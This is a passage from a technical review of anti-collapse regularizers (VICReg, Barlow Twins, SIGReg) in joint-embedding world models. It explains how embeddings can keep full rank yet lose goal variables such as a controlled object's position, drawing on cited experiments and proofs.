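| Learner | Neither term | Variance only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | Collapse | 57.5 | 68.6 |
| SimSiam without predictor or batch normalization | Collapse | 56.8 | 66.1 |
| SimSiam | 67.9 | 68.1 | 67.6 |
| BYOL | 69.3 | 70.2 | 69.5 |

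In the two learners that otherwise collapse, the variance term makes the encoder usable and the covariance term adds another 9 to 11 points. SimSiam and BYOL, which have their own protection against collapse, gain little from either term.

An embedding can have a collapsed direction even when its covariance penalty is small. Suppose an embedding has 192 coordinates, each with variance 1, and every pair has a covariance of −1/191. The variance of their sum is 192 − 192 = 0, so the direction (1, 1, …, 1) has collapsed. The penalty is only 1/191, or about 0.005, whereas it would be 191 if all 192 coordinates were identical. Losing one direction may therefore barely raise the penalty, even if that direction held the block's angle.

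### Barlow Twins and whitening

VICReg takes its covariance term from *Barlow Twins* (2021), which compares coordinates across the two versions of each observation. Let Rᵢⱼ be the correlation between coordinate i for one version and coordinate j for the other. The loss, which *BarlowRL* (2023) carries over to reinforcement learning, is

Σᵢ (1 − Rᵢᵢ)² + λ Σ Rᵢⱼ², with the second sum over all i ≠ j.

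The target for R is the identity matrix, so each coordinate should correlate perfectly with itself across versions and have no correlation with the others. Three copies of one variable would incur a penalty of 6λ.

The entries of R are correlations, so multiplying a coordinate by 0.01 doesn't change the loss. An encoder could therefore minimize the Barlow Twins loss with an angle coordinate 100 times smaller in scale than its position coordinates. A classifier trained on the embeddings can compensate by giving the angle coordinate a large weight, but Euclidean latent distance weights all coordinates equally. VICReg avoids the problem because, as *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) explains, it constrains the covariance matrix of each version separately and doesn't normalize the variances away.

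Whitening, which Hua and colleagues used as a final layer, turns the same aim into a hard constraint by making the batch covariance the identity matrix. No other loss can outweigh this constraint, but whitening fails if a component has zero variance.

### SIGReg

SIGReg, which *LeJEPA* (2025) introduced, constrains the whole distribution. In LeWM, it works as follows:

1. Draw 1,024 random directions of length 1 in the embedding space.
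2. Project all the embeddings in the batch onto each direction, which gives one list of numbers h₁ to h_N per direction.
3. Measure how far each list departs from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, using the Epps–Pulley test.
4. Average the results over all directions.

The Epps–Pulley test compares characteristic functions, which are transforms that determine a distribution completely:

T = ∫ w(t) |(1/N) Σ exp(i t hₙ) − exp(−t²/2)|² dt.

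Here i is the imaginary unit, exp(−t²/2) is the characteristic function of the Gaussian, and w(t) is a weighting function. If every embedding is zero, the batch average is 1 at every t, so the squared gap at t = 1 is (1 − 0.607)², or about 0.155.

Testing one direction at a time is enough in principle because two distributions are the same if all their one-dimensional projections match (the Cramér–Wold theorem). With unlimited data and directions, SIGReg is therefore zero only for a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction.

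In practice, a computer evaluates the integral at a finite number of points. *ATLAS* (Fang, Yao and Cheng, 2026) proves that some non-Gaussian distributions pass any such test. These distributions still have identity covariance, so they vary in every direction, and only their non-Gaussian shape goes undetected. Maes and colleagues found that the number of directions and integration points made little difference to planning.

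The argument for Gaussian embeddings assumes that the downstream task is unknown. *LeJEPA* proves that Gaussian embeddings with equal variance in every direction uniquely minimize the worst-case risk on downstream tasks. A simple analogue holds for metric leverage: if the total variance is fixed and a goal might depend on any direction, equal variances maximize the smallest share of squared distance that any direction contributes, at 1/d. But this argument only covers directions in the embedding, so it doesn't protect a variable that the encoder left out.

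### Restoring a weak angle

In the earlier example, where the encoder multiplies the block's angle by 0.01, the planner ranked outcome A (block 80 degrees off) above outcome B (block 5 millimetres to one side).

Equalizing the variances means dividing the angle coordinate by its standard deviation, 0.01. The cost of A rises from 0.0004 to (0.02/0.01)² = 4, while the cost of B stays at 0.0025, so the planner now chooses B. All three metric leverages are 2, and the effective rank rises from 2.001 to 3.

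The regularizers don't all push an encoder towards this result. Let x, y and θ be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, let b be the brightness of a lamp with the same distribution, and suppose that both versions of each observation have the same embedding:

| Embedding | VICReg variance term | VICReg covariance term | Barlow Twins | SIGReg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y, θ) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
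| (x, x, x) | 0 | 2 | 6λ | Positive |
| (x, y, 0.01θ) | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | Positive |
| (x, y, 0) | 0.33 | 0 | Undefined | Positive |
| (x, y, (x² − 1)/√2) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Positive |
| (x, y, b) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rescaling cannot help if the encoder has lost the angle completely, because multiplying the last coordinate of (x, y, 0) by any number still gives 0.

During training, the regularizer acts on the encoder, which still receives the whole image and could learn the angle. But the encoder could instead fill the empty coordinate with the lamp's brightness, which satisfies all the regularizers. It could also use (x² − 1)/√2, which satisfies VICReg because it has variance 1 and no correlation with x or y, even though it depends only on x. SIGReg penalizes this value because it never falls below −0.71 and so isn't Gaussian.

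Rescaling also amplifies noise. Suppose the weak coordinate is 0.01θ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Its total standard deviation is 0.0141, and dividing by that leaves 0.71θ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.71. Noise still makes up half the variance, but it now affects the planner's choice. A noise difference of 0.02 added 0.0004 to the cost of a correctly placed block before rescaling and adds 2 afterward, which is 800 times the cost of outcome B. Noise in directions the task doesn't use can therefore interfere with planning.

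### Removing the regularizer from LeWM

Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, compare LeWM with versions trained without SIGReg. Without it, the squared error of predictions 25 environment steps ahead fell to about two millionths, more than four orders of magnitude below that of the healthy models. Success in planning also fell on every task. The table gives success rates in percent, with the tasks in the order the paper generally uses, and adds a separate test of healthy models on 256 episodes per task:

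| Task | Without SIGReg | Healthy LeWM | Healthy LeWM, 256 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2 | 92 | 90.6 |
| TwoRoom | 40 | 88 | 85.2 |
| Reacher | 18 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| OGBench-Cube | 48 | 74 | 68.4 |

Most figures in the main comparison come from 50 episodes with one random seed, but the healthy model's Reacher figure comes from five seeds. The 2% on Push-T is therefore one success in 50 episodes. With 50 episodes per model, the 26-point gap on OGBench-Cube is nearly three standard errors, so it is also unlikely to be due to chance.

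The drop in success suggests that distinctions were lost. Lower prediction error alone doesn't show a loss of information, because uniform shrinkage would also lower it without changing the planner's ranking. The comparison doesn't include eigenvalues, so it can't show whether the representation collapsed completely or kept a very low effective rank, like those *H-JEPA* reports without SIGReg.

The collapsed model still succeeds in 48% of OGBench-Cube episodes, so many of them evidently require little information from latent distance. A healthy model's 74% success rate there is therefore a weaker indication of how good its embedding is than the 92% on Push-T. Min and colleagues found further evidence of this when they ranked 300 candidate action sequences for each start. On OGBench-Cube, even healthy models' latent distances had almost no correlation with the physical errors, including when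 the models encoded the real outcomes instead of predicted ones.

### LeWM and PLDM in planning tests

LeWM's regularization weight doesn't need fine tuning. Maes and colleagues report that success on Push-T stays above 80% for SIGReg weights between 0.01 and 0.2, peaking near 0.09. Success falls sharply at 0.5, which they attribute to the regularizer dominating the prediction loss.

PLDM, which Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, adds six terms to the prediction loss in the version that Maes and colleagues give:

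- Two terms control variance and covariance across the batch at each time step.
- Two more do the same across the time steps of each trajectory.
- A smoothness term pulls consecutive embeddings together.
- An inverse-dynamics term requires a small network to recover the action from two consecutive embeddings.

Sobal and colleagues compared PLDM with five reinforcement learning methods on navigation tasks. In a two-room task with good training data, PLDM reached the goal in 79.6% of attempts, the lowest rate of the six. When no training trajectory passed through the door, its rate fell to 34.4%, second to HILP's 100%. PLDM performed best in mazes with unfamiliar layouts. A model with VICReg-style terms can therefore support planning, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the variance and covariance terms. The goals were positions, so the results also don't show whether those terms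 would preserve an object's angle.

Maes and colleagues report average success rates on Push-T of 96% for LeWM, 92% for DINO-WM and 78% for PLDM over three training runs. LeWM also did best on Reacher, but DINO-WM did slightly better on OGBench-Cube, and both other models beat LeWM on TwoRoom. They suggest that LeWM did worse on TwoRoom because a scene with so few variables is a poor match for a Gaussian in a high-dimensional space.

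The gap between LeWM and PLDM can't be credited entirely to SIGReg. A search over loss weights had set PLDM's inverse-dynamics term to zero, so the baseline lacked part of the original design. The choice of planner also affects the gap. When Adam, a gradient-based optimizer, replaced the cross-entropy method, LeWM succeeded 84% of the time and PLDM 80%. Without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the predictor during training, LeWM's success rate fell to 78%. The experiments are good evidence that one regularizer is enough for stable training, but not that SIGReg preserves goal variables better than VICReg's terms do.

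### When the regularizer is too weak

VICReg's terms and SIGReg are penalties, so their effect depends on the rest of the loss. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* proves that with either one, a constant embedding no longer minimizes the total loss. With the paper's weights for VICReg's terms, a constant embedding incurs a penalty of at least 0.02 × 25 × 0.99 = 0.495. The proof assumes that training can find a varied embedding with a lower total loss. It rules out only complete collapse, so the encoder could still use very few dimensions.

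The same paper describes such an encoder, an image network trained to produce matching representations for two versions of a picture, predict hidden patches, and satisfy SIGReg. The effective rank settled at 9.4 out of a possible 256, compared with 87.5 when a contrastive loss replaced the squared-error agreement loss.

The paper's explanation is a gradient imbalance, in which the agreement loss pulled embeddings together more strongly than SIGReg, at a weight of 0.05, pushed them apart. Patch prediction doesn't seem to have been the main cause, since training with prediction and SIGReg but no agreement loss gave an effective rank of 54.3. Raising SIGReg's weight increased the rank but lowered accuracy. In a world model, the loss for predicting the next embedding could pull embeddings together in a similar way.

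The formula for SIGReg suggests how the imbalance could arise. If the projections along a direction are Gaussian with a small standard deviation σ, their characteristic function is

exp(−t²σ²/2) ≈ 1 − t²σ²/2.

Near collapse, the penalty therefore depends on σ², like the version of the hinge that VICReg avoids. An agreement loss that rises faster with σ² than the penalty falls can keep the variance in that direction at zero. The penalty's push against collapse is especially weak if only one direction is missing, because in a 192-dimensional space this removes an average of 1/192, or about 0.5%, of the variance of a random projection. This is an inference from the formula, and the paper doesn't test it.

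Some of the paper's results don't fit its explanation. SIGReg alone, with no opposing loss, produced an effective rank of only 7.3. The results table lists an effective rank of 164.5 for agreement and prediction without any regularizer, but the text describes that run as collapsed to a low rank. The paper therefore provides good evidence that including SIGReg doesn't ensure a high rank, but weaker evidence about why. *The Sense Paradigm for World Models* reports high effective ranks for LeWM, so a low rank isn't inevitable either.

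Higher rank also improved accuracy only slightly in these experiments. The encoder with an effective rank of 9.4 scored 49.2% on a linear probe, while one trained with a contrastive loss and VICReg's terms had an effective rank of 248.4 and scored 51.1%.

### What a zero penalty means

Suppose that training succeeds completely and the penalty is zero over the whole data distribution. Then for every direction u of length 1:

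- Whitening and SIGReg guarantee that Var(uᵀz) = 1.
- VICReg guarantees that Var(uᵀz) is at least 0.9999.
- Barlow Twins guarantees that Var(uᵀz) is positive, but sets no minimum.

These variances are taken over pooled data. LeWM trains on batches of 128 short clips and applies SIGReg separately at each position in the clip, so the regularizer never compares two moments from the same clip. The total variance in a direction can be 1 even if 99.9% of it lies between episodes and 0.1% within them, but a planner has to compare outcomes that start from the same scene.

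The regularizers also don't determine which observation receives which embedding. In the four-scene example, the healthy encoder placed the scenes at the corners of a square. Swapping the embeddings of the straight and turned blocks on the left leaves the same four points, so every regularizer that depends only on the embeddings' distribution keeps the same value. After the swap, the straight block on the left is embedded closer to the turned block on the right (distance 2) than to the straight block on the right (distance 2.83).

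Fang and colleagues prove a general version of this for a regularizer that, like SIGReg, compares projections with a Gaussian. Two encoders can have the same penalty but different distances between states. Fang and colleagues also measured how well a state's distance from the training data predicted planning failures in LeWM on Push-T. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.76 for features inside the encoder but only 0.44 for the final embedding, which SIGReg regularizes.

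The regularizers also don't guarantee which variables produce the spread. The embeddings (x, y, θ) and (x, y, b) have the same distribution, so a regularizer that depends only on the distribution cannot favour the block's angle θ over the lamp's brightness b.

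## Why a full-rank embedding can still leave out the goal

Encoding a block's angle or a lamp's brightness may satisfy an anti-collapse regularizer equally well, but encoding the brightness can give a lower prediction loss. If the lamp stays equally bright throughout an episode, its next value is easy to predict, whereas the angle changes when the robot pushes the block. An encoder can therefore lower its loss by using its coordinates to encode the lighting, the wallpaper and the camera position. These features differ between episodes, so the embeddings can still vary in every direction and have a high effective rank. But the features don't help a planner compare outcomes within a single scene, where they stay the same.

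In exact slow-feature collapse, every frame of an episode has the same embedding. If the start and the goal come from the same episode, the goal's confusable set then contains every state the robot can reach in that scene, so the planner cannot use latent distance to choose between plans.

### Variance within and between episodes

The total variance of a set of embeddings is the variance within episodes plus the variance of the episode averages. *H-JEPA* defines the degree of slow-feature collapse by the share that lies within episodes:

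χ = (average variance within an episode) / (total variance),

where both variances are sums over all coordinates. At exact collapse χ is 0, so a lower value means a more collapsed encoder.

Effective rank is blind to this share. Suppose an embedding has 192 coordinates, and coordinate k is

zₖ = √0.99 · bₖ + √0.01 · xₖ,

where bₖ depends only on the scene and xₖ varies in the same way within every episode. If all these variables are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the covariance matrix is the identity and the effective rank is 192, yet χ is only 0.01. The average squared distance is 384 between frames from different episodes and 3.84 between independent frames from the same one.

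Planning can still work when χ is low. The scene contributes equally to every outcome in an episode, so it cancels when the planner subtracts the goal's embedding. The small remainder can still rank the outcomes correctly, but the predictor has to be very precise. If its squared error is 2% of each coordinate's variance, the total squared error is 3.84, which equals the average squared distance between two states in the same scene.

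### A dot on a fixed background

The first demonstration was *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), by Sobal and colleagues, who later developed PLDM. They trained joint-embedding world models on a million short videos of a dot moving around a square, with the dot's displacement at each step given as the action. The background was either random noise or a photograph. In some videos it changed every frame, and in others it stayed fixed for all 17 frames but differed between videos.

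Sobal and colleagues then trained a linear probe to recover the dot's position. The probe worked well when the background changed but failed when it was fixed, both for a model with VICReg's variance and covariance terms and for one with SimCLR's contrastive loss. It failed even though the researchers tuned the training settings separately for each type and level of noise. A model that reconstructed the images could still locate the dot when the brightest background pixel was 1.5 times as bright as the dot, so the dot was visible enough to learn.

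A second experiment removed the background and used three dots, each in its own colour channel. One stayed still during a video, one followed the actions, and one moved according to actions that the model never received. The dots move in a square with sides of length 1, and the figures below are root-mean-square errors per coordinate:

| Model | Stationary dot | Controlled dot | Randomly moving dot |
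|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg terms | 0.066 | 0.277 | 0.273 |
| SimCLR loss | 0.025 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Image reconstruction | 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.182 |
| Supervised training on positions | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 |
| Untrained network | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.278 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.289 | 0.304 | 0.304 |

The chance level that *H-JEPA* gives, 0.235, is the untrained network's error on the controlled dot. Always guessing the centre gives an error of 0.304. By either standard, the model with VICReg's terms learned little about the dot it was supposed to control, and its error on that dot was no better than the untrained network's.

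The probe read the embeddings that the predictor produced from the first image onward, so a large error could come from the predictor as well as the encoder. The randomly moving dot helps to separate these two sources of error. No model could predict that dot's later movements, so the supervised network's error of 0.180 is roughly what a model can achieve from the starting position alone. The VICReg model's error of 0.273 is much closer to the error from always predicting the centre, which suggests that its embedding hardly contained even the starting position. The SimCLR model's error of 0.193 is close to 0.180, so it may have kept the starting positions and failed to use the actions.

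### An encoder of the background alone

Sobal and colleagues also described an encoder that achieves zero loss while ignoring the dot. It copies a few hundred background pixels into its coordinates. If the noise is Gaussian and independent from pixel to pixel, the coordinates have enough variance and no correlation, so VICReg's variance and covariance terms are zero. The background doesn't change over time, so a predictor that copies its input makes no error.

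*H-JEPA* proves a more general result, which doesn't depend on pixel noise or on VICReg. It makes three assumptions:

- The scene, b, stays constant during an episode, and any single frame is enough to identify it.
- Scenes vary continuously between episodes, so no particular scene has a positive probability.
- The regularizer depends only on the pooled distribution of single embeddings, and some target distribution makes it zero. For SIGReg, the target is a Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction.

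The proof constructs an encoder of the scene alone, with zero prediction error and zero penalty:

1. Convert the scene into a number u that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If scenes differ only in brightness, u can be the brightness percentile, so a scene brighter than 30% of the others gets u = 0.30.
2. Convert u into a draw from the target distribution. For a two-dimensional Gaussian, split the digits of u into two numbers, which are then independent and uniform. For instance, u = 0.31415926 gives 0.3452 and 0.1196. The Gaussian values at those percentiles are about −0.40 and −1.18, so the scene's embedding is (−0.40, −1.18). More coordinates require splitting the digits into more numbers.
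3. Give every frame the embedding of its scene. All frames of an episode now share one embedding.
4. Let the predictor output its input and ignore the action. The next embedding equals the current one, so the prediction error is zero.
5. Pool the embeddings from all episodes. By step 2 they follow the target distribution, so the penalty is zero as well.

When the target distribution is SIGReg's, this encoder's embeddings have full effective rank but contain no information about the robot or the objects it moves. The same result holds for variance and covariance terms, whitening and entropy penalties, because they also depend only on the pooled distribution. Only a regularizer that compares embeddings across time can exclude this encoder.

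The proof shows only that the loss cannot rule out a full-rank embedding that leaves out the goal. No one expects a neural network to split the digits of a percentile, as the construction in the proof does, but a real network could reach such an embedding more simply, for example by copying pixels. The proof does not show whether training would produce one.

### What unpredictable content costs

A regularizer forces the coordinates to vary, so the encoder has to fill them with information that varies. *H-JEPA* derives the minimum prediction error for each choice of what to encode. Even given the complete state of the world and the action, the next embedding may be partly uncertain, because a push can slip or a person can walk past. Let ν be the variance that remains, summed over coordinates.

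A predictor receives only the current embedding and the action. The embedding is a function of the state, so the predictor cannot know more than the observer does. Its best guess is the average of the possible next embeddings, and its mean squared error is the variance around that average. Therefore

prediction error ≥ ν.

The least possible error is zero exactly when the current embedding and the action determine the next embedding. Here is what four candidates for a single coordinate would cost, if each has variance 1 and the embedding contains whatever else is useful for predicting it:

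| Content of the coordinate | Least squared error |
|---|---|
| Brightness of a lamp that never changes during an episode | 0 |
| Position of an arm that follows its commands exactly | 0 |
| Position of a block, when slipping adds a variance of 0.05 per step | 0.05 |
| Colour of a screen that changes at random every frame | 1 |

SIGReg treats these coordinates the same if all four are Gaussian, but the prediction loss favours the lamp over the block. Because it also favours the block over the screen, changing backgrounds did little damage in the dot experiments.

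Tang and colleagues' analysis illustrates the same preference. In their cube-and-gripper example, a two-column embedding kept the side of the table the cube was on, which had an eigenvalue of 0.8. If half the episodes are recorded under a bright lamp and half under a dim one, and the lamp never changes during an episode, the transition matrix has a second eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, which separates bright from dim. The two columns then hold the constant eigenvector and the lamp's brightness, leaving no room for the cube's position. With 200 lighting conditions, there would be 200 eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1, more than enough to fill 192 columns.

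That calculation averages over actions. If the predictor receives the action, the lamp and a perfectly controlled arm both add nothing to the loss, so the bound doesn't favor either. In the three-dot experiment, *H-JEPA* presents its errors as following the order of ν. But the controlled dot moved exactly as commanded, so its ν was zero, like the stationary dot's, yet under VICReg's terms the controlled dot's error was about as large as the random dot's.

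Training must therefore favor some solutions over others, which *H-JEPA* attributes to the implicit bias of gradient descent. One likely reason is that a predictor can learn to copy its input very quickly, but has to learn what the actions do before it can follow a controlled object.

### Variables that help to predict others

Judging variables one at a time can also mislead, because an unpredictable variable may help predict something else. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that a joint-embedding model selects whole sets of variables. Among the sets that fit its embedding, the loss favours the one whose current values carry the most information about its own next values.

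Their example is a traffic light that turns red or green at random and a cyclist who rides or stops. The light's present colour fully determines what the cyclist does one step later. Each variable alone carries zero bits about its own future, but together they carry one bit about their joint future, because the light predicts the cyclist's next action. An encoder may therefore keep the light even though the light itself is unpredictable.

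Levy and colleagues tested this with an encoder that had only three coordinates and images that contained a light and two photographs. One photograph changed at each step, and the light's next colour was always random. A probe could recover the light's colour from the embedding more accurately as the light more often determined which photograph changed.

For a robot, this means that if an encoder represents a block, training somewhat favors also representing the gripper that pushes it. But fixed content still has an advantage, because two bits of unchanging background carry two bits about their future, while the two bits used for the light and the cyclist carry only one. In one case that Levy and colleagues cite, even a small fixed pattern took over most of an embedding, while a pattern that changed at every observation did not. In another, a model of the game Pong kept the slowly changing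 score and suppressed the ball.

### How many scenes it takes

The proof for the background encoder assumes that scenes vary continuously, but a dataset contains a finite number of episodes (74,530 in the copy of DROID used in *H-JEPA*). An encoder of the scene alone would therefore produce a finite set of points, which is not a true Gaussian, but the difference would be hard to detect in the small batches a regularizer works on. If a batch contains 256 clips from randomly chosen episodes, the expected number of pairs from the same episode is (256 × 255 / 2) / 74,530, or about 0.44, so most batches would look like 256 independent draws from a Gaussian.

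Having few scenes offers some protection. After centring, K distinct points span at most K − 1 directions, so with ten scenes, an encoder that represents only the scene has variance in at most nine directions. Filling 192 directions would take at least 193 scenes. With a single scene, the encoder would give every observation the same embedding, and SIGReg penalizes this complete collapse.

The difference between datasets in *H-JEPA* fits this account. SIGReg was enough for simulated tasks with a fixed camera and background, but the same kind of model failed on DROID, where the room, lighting and objects change from episode to episode. Differences between episodes made up 75% of the latent variance on DROID and 28% on OGBench-Cube.

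A slowly changing background can also cause this failure. Gulati and Nemenman (2026), in *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, repeated the moving-dot experiment with SimCLR's loss and varied how quickly the background noise changed. The probe's error rose steadily as the noise became more persistent, and approached the level of random guessing when the noise was fixed. Training on longer videos didn't remove the failure, since the model can identify a long video by its persistent background as easily as a short one.

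The same failure occurred with a different contrastive method and a two-coordinate embedding, on recordings of a real pendulum with added noise. Without noise, or with noise that changed at every frame, the embeddings formed a ring that followed the pendulum's angle. When the noise stayed fixed within each recording, the ring broke into clusters, one for each recording. Within a cluster, the embeddings still traced an arc as the pendulum swung, but the arcs from different recordings didn't line up. The encoder had therefore kept some information about the motion, but in a form that a probe trained across recordings couldn't use.

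### Pooling time steps

SIGReg could in principle detect that an episode's embeddings are all alike if it tested several time steps together, which it does not do in LeWM. *H-JEPA* calculates how much protection testing them together would give.

The calculation uses the fact that this version of SIGReg multiplies the squared gap from the Gaussian by n, the number of embeddings in the test. For n independent draws from the right Gaussian, the squared gap is proportional to 1/n on average, so the penalty has the same expected value, κ, whatever the batch size. Now suppose the encoder has collapsed and the test pools T time steps from each clip:

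1. The n embeddings contain only n/T distinct values, each repeated T times.
2. Repeating every value equally often leaves the batch average unchanged, so the expected squared gap is that of n/T draws, which is T times as large.
3. The test still multiplies by n, so the expected penalty is Tκ instead of κ.

With a SIGReg weight of λ, the collapsed encoder therefore pays an extra

Δ = λ(T − 1)κ.

If the test handles each time step separately, every embedding in it comes from a different clip, so Δ is zero. Even if the test pools time steps, the barrier can be tiny, about 0.0013 for T = 8, κ = 1.2 and λ = 0.000156. A healthy encoder's embeddings aren't perfectly Gaussian, so its penalty may exceed κ by more than that.

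*H-JEPA* tested the barrier on DROID with a ladder of five SIGReg weights, each about twice the one before, and three training runs at each weight. DROID has no simulator, so the paper scores a plan by how closely the gripper's path follows an expert's. A score of 100% means the same path, 0% is what an arm that never moves would get, and a negative score is worse than not moving. The paper also measured how much the model's predictions changed when it received the actions from a different episode:

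| SIGReg weight | Epoch when plans became clearly worse than not moving | Epoch when predictions nearly stopped depending on actions | Best score before that (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000098 | 7 | 13 | −0.64 |
| 0.0000195 | 21 | 20 | 3.35 |
| 0.0000391 | 27 | 26 | 0.63 |
| 0.0000781 | 34 | 39 | 5.86 |
| 0.000156 | 48 | 57 | 8.38 |

All fifteen runs collapsed, though a larger weight delayed the collapse. In every run that continued past epoch 50, χ ended between 0.008 and 0.016, so at least 98.4% of the variance lay between episodes. At the largest weight, the final planning score was −81%.

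The ladder covers only a sixteenfold range of small weights, so a much larger weight might still work with pooled time steps. A separate grid of runs used a weight of 0.08 and tested each time step on its own. SIGReg kept the effective rank high in this grid, but planning scores stayed close to zero without an additional loss for recovering actions. These runs are the most direct evidence that a high effective rank doesn't make an embedding useful for reaching goals.

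χ alone does not measure planning quality. A model that also learned to recover actions had a χ of only 0.12, yet it reached a planning score of 30.7%. Most of its variance still described the scene, but the remaining 12% evidently included information about the arm.

### A random picture behind the cube

DROID differs from the simulated tasks in many ways besides its backgrounds. In *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the background using OGBench-Cube. They replaced everything at least a metre from the camera with a photograph, using a new one for each episode and keeping it fixed throughout, and left the arm, cube and physics unchanged. They then trained LeWM on the original and modified versions with identical settings.

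LeWM's success rate fell from 74% to 52%. Probes on the frozen embeddings suggest why:

| | Original background | Random background |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM's planning success (%) | 74 | 52 |
| Error in the cube's position (cm) | 1.27 | 10.49 |
| Error in the gripper's position (cm) | 2.74 | 13.01 |

The task counts as solved if the cube is within 4 centimetres of its goal, so an average error of more than 10 centimetres is far too large. The probes were small nonlinear networks, so it is unlikely that the embeddings still held the positions in a slightly more complicated form. Chen and colleagues call this failure static collapse. In their plots, LeWM's embeddings form a tight cluster for each episode, even though the arm and cube move.

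The planning result comes from 50 episodes with one evaluation seed. LeWM's drop is 11 episodes, a little over two standard errors if the two sets of episodes are independent, so its exact size is uncertain. DINO-WM, whose frozen encoder cannot collapse onto the new backgrounds, also fell, from 78% to 68%. Some of LeWM's drop may come from the harder images, though DINO-WM's difference of five episodes could also be chance.

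The 52% success rate overstates how much information the model retained, because the evaluation counts an episode as a success if the cube already satisfies the goal at the start. A nearly uninformative distance may also yield almost as high a rate on this task, since LeWM without SIGReg reached 48% in tests by Min and colleagues, though under different settings.

A similar failure occurs without the artificial random photographs. On LIBERO-Object, where a robot arm handles one of several objects in a cluttered scene, LeWM succeeded in 14% of episodes and DINO-WM in 68%. A probe that predicted the gripper's position from LeWM's embeddings had an error of 10.67 centimetres. When Chen and colleagues added a loss that compares frames within an episode, LeWM's success rate rose to 54% on LIBERO-Object and to 78% on the cube task with random backgrounds, so its architecture could retain more of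 the information needed for planning.

### Losing the ball that defines the goal

An encoder can also omit the goal when the background never changes. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) built an environment where a white ball bounces off the walls by itself and a red ball moves only in response to actions. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one. They trained a small version of LeWM on this environment, using SIGReg and 128 embedding coordinates.

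They then drew pairs of observations and compared the latent distance between them with how far each ball had moved. The rank correlation was 0.40 for the white ball and −0.0008 for the red one. The latent distances were widely spread, so the encoder hadn't collapsed to a point. But the planner's cost hardly depended on the red ball, which the planner was supposed to move. When the goal was four steps away, the planner succeeded in 1.1% of attempts.

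A near-zero correlation between latent distance and differences in the true state is weak evidence by itself that an embedding lacks information. On Reacher, this correlation was only 0.010 for LeWM, yet its planner succeeded 84.8% of the time. In the two-ball environment, however, probing showed that the red ball's position was missing from the embedding. A nonlinear probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.9999 with the white ball's true position, but only 0.06 with the red ball's. The probe's squared error for the red ball was about 1.01 times the variance of the ball's position, slightly worse than always guessing the average.

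Zhu and colleagues call this physical representation laziness. It is not slow-feature collapse in the strict sense, because the white ball moves during every episode. The predictability bound doesn't explain it either. A predictor can compute the white ball's path from the last three frames and the red ball's path from the actions, so encoding both should add almost no prediction error.

A model can predict the fixed backgrounds, the stationary dot and the white ball without using the actions. Predicting the controlled dot and the red ball requires the actions, and in each case the encoder lost them. This pattern suggests that the model first learns whatever it can predict without learning the effects of actions, but no experiment here tests that directly. The pattern also counts against a suggestion by Levy and colleagues that a model which receives actions should favour the things an agent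 can affect. They note that this still needs testing with real actions.

### An auxiliary head for object positions

The remedy of Zhu and colleagues is to tell the encoder which objects matter. During training, a small auxiliary head must recover each object's bounding box from the embedding. A box b consists of the horizontal and vertical position of its centre, its width and its height. Several white balls look identical, so it would be arbitrary to call one of them the first. The head's target is therefore a set of sums over the objects,

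Σᵢ cos(ω · bᵢ) and Σᵢ sin(ω · bᵢ),

for several fixed frequency vectors ω. Swapping two identical balls leaves every sum unchanged, while moving one of them generally changes the sums. The same loss also applies to predicted embeddings, so the predictor has to preserve the positions too. After training, the head is no longer needed.

The change in planning success was very large. In each cell below, the first figure is LeWM's success rate in percent and the second is the rate with the auxiliary head:

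| Bouncing balls besides the red one | Goal 4 steps away | Goal 6 steps away | Goal 8 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 → 92.4 | 0.2 → 78.7 | 0.0 → 62.1 |
| 3 | 2.7 → 81.2 | 0.8 → 59.4 | 0.0 → 29.4 |
| 6 | 1.9 → 67.2 | 0.1 → 43.7 | 0.4 → 13.0 |

These rates are averages over five planning seeds with 200 episodes each, and an attempt succeeds only if the red ball ends within one pixel of the right place. The head also let the probes recover the red ball, with the correlation rising from 0.06 to 0.9998. But in the two-ball environment, it slightly lowered the correlation between latent distance and the white ball's movement, from 0.42 to 0.33.

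Most of the benefit seems to come from the positions themselves rather than the cosine and sine sums. With three bouncing balls and a goal four steps away, a plain list of box coordinates gave a success rate of 76.8%, compared with 81.2% for the sums. Adding random errors to the boxes lowered the rate only to 75.9%, which is encouraging for real video, where the boxes would have to come from an imperfect detector. The depth of the head matters more. Zhu and colleagues kept it shallow because the failure began to return with slightly deeper heads. A deeper head may be able to extract a position that the encoder represents only faintly, so training would do less to improve the encoder.

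On standard tasks, where LeWM already represents the relevant positions, the gains were modest, from 91.2% to 95.2% on Push-T and from 66.4% to 70.0% on OGBench-Cube. Small gains are expected here if the head mainly supplies missing information.

The head cannot be expected to supply a variable that its target leaves out. An upright bounding box describes an object's angle only indirectly, through its width and height. On OGBench-Cube, probes could recover the cube's position but not its rotation about the vertical axis, with or without the head. A plain cube looks the same after a quarter turn, so the image may not determine that rotation. Success on this task depends only on position, so the success rate would not reveal any loss of rotation information.

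An auxiliary target can sometimes help an encoder retain a variable that the target doesn't include. Levy and colleagues trained an encoder on sequences in which one picture often reappeared in a second position at the next step. When they rewarded the encoder for reconstructing only the first picture, a probe could recover the second almost as well, while two unrelated pictures became harder to recover. The experiment used one training run per setting and an encoder with three coordinates. It suggests that using an object's velocity as a target, for example, could also make its position easier to recover and something else in the scene harder to recover.

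## Using actions and time to recover what the agent controls

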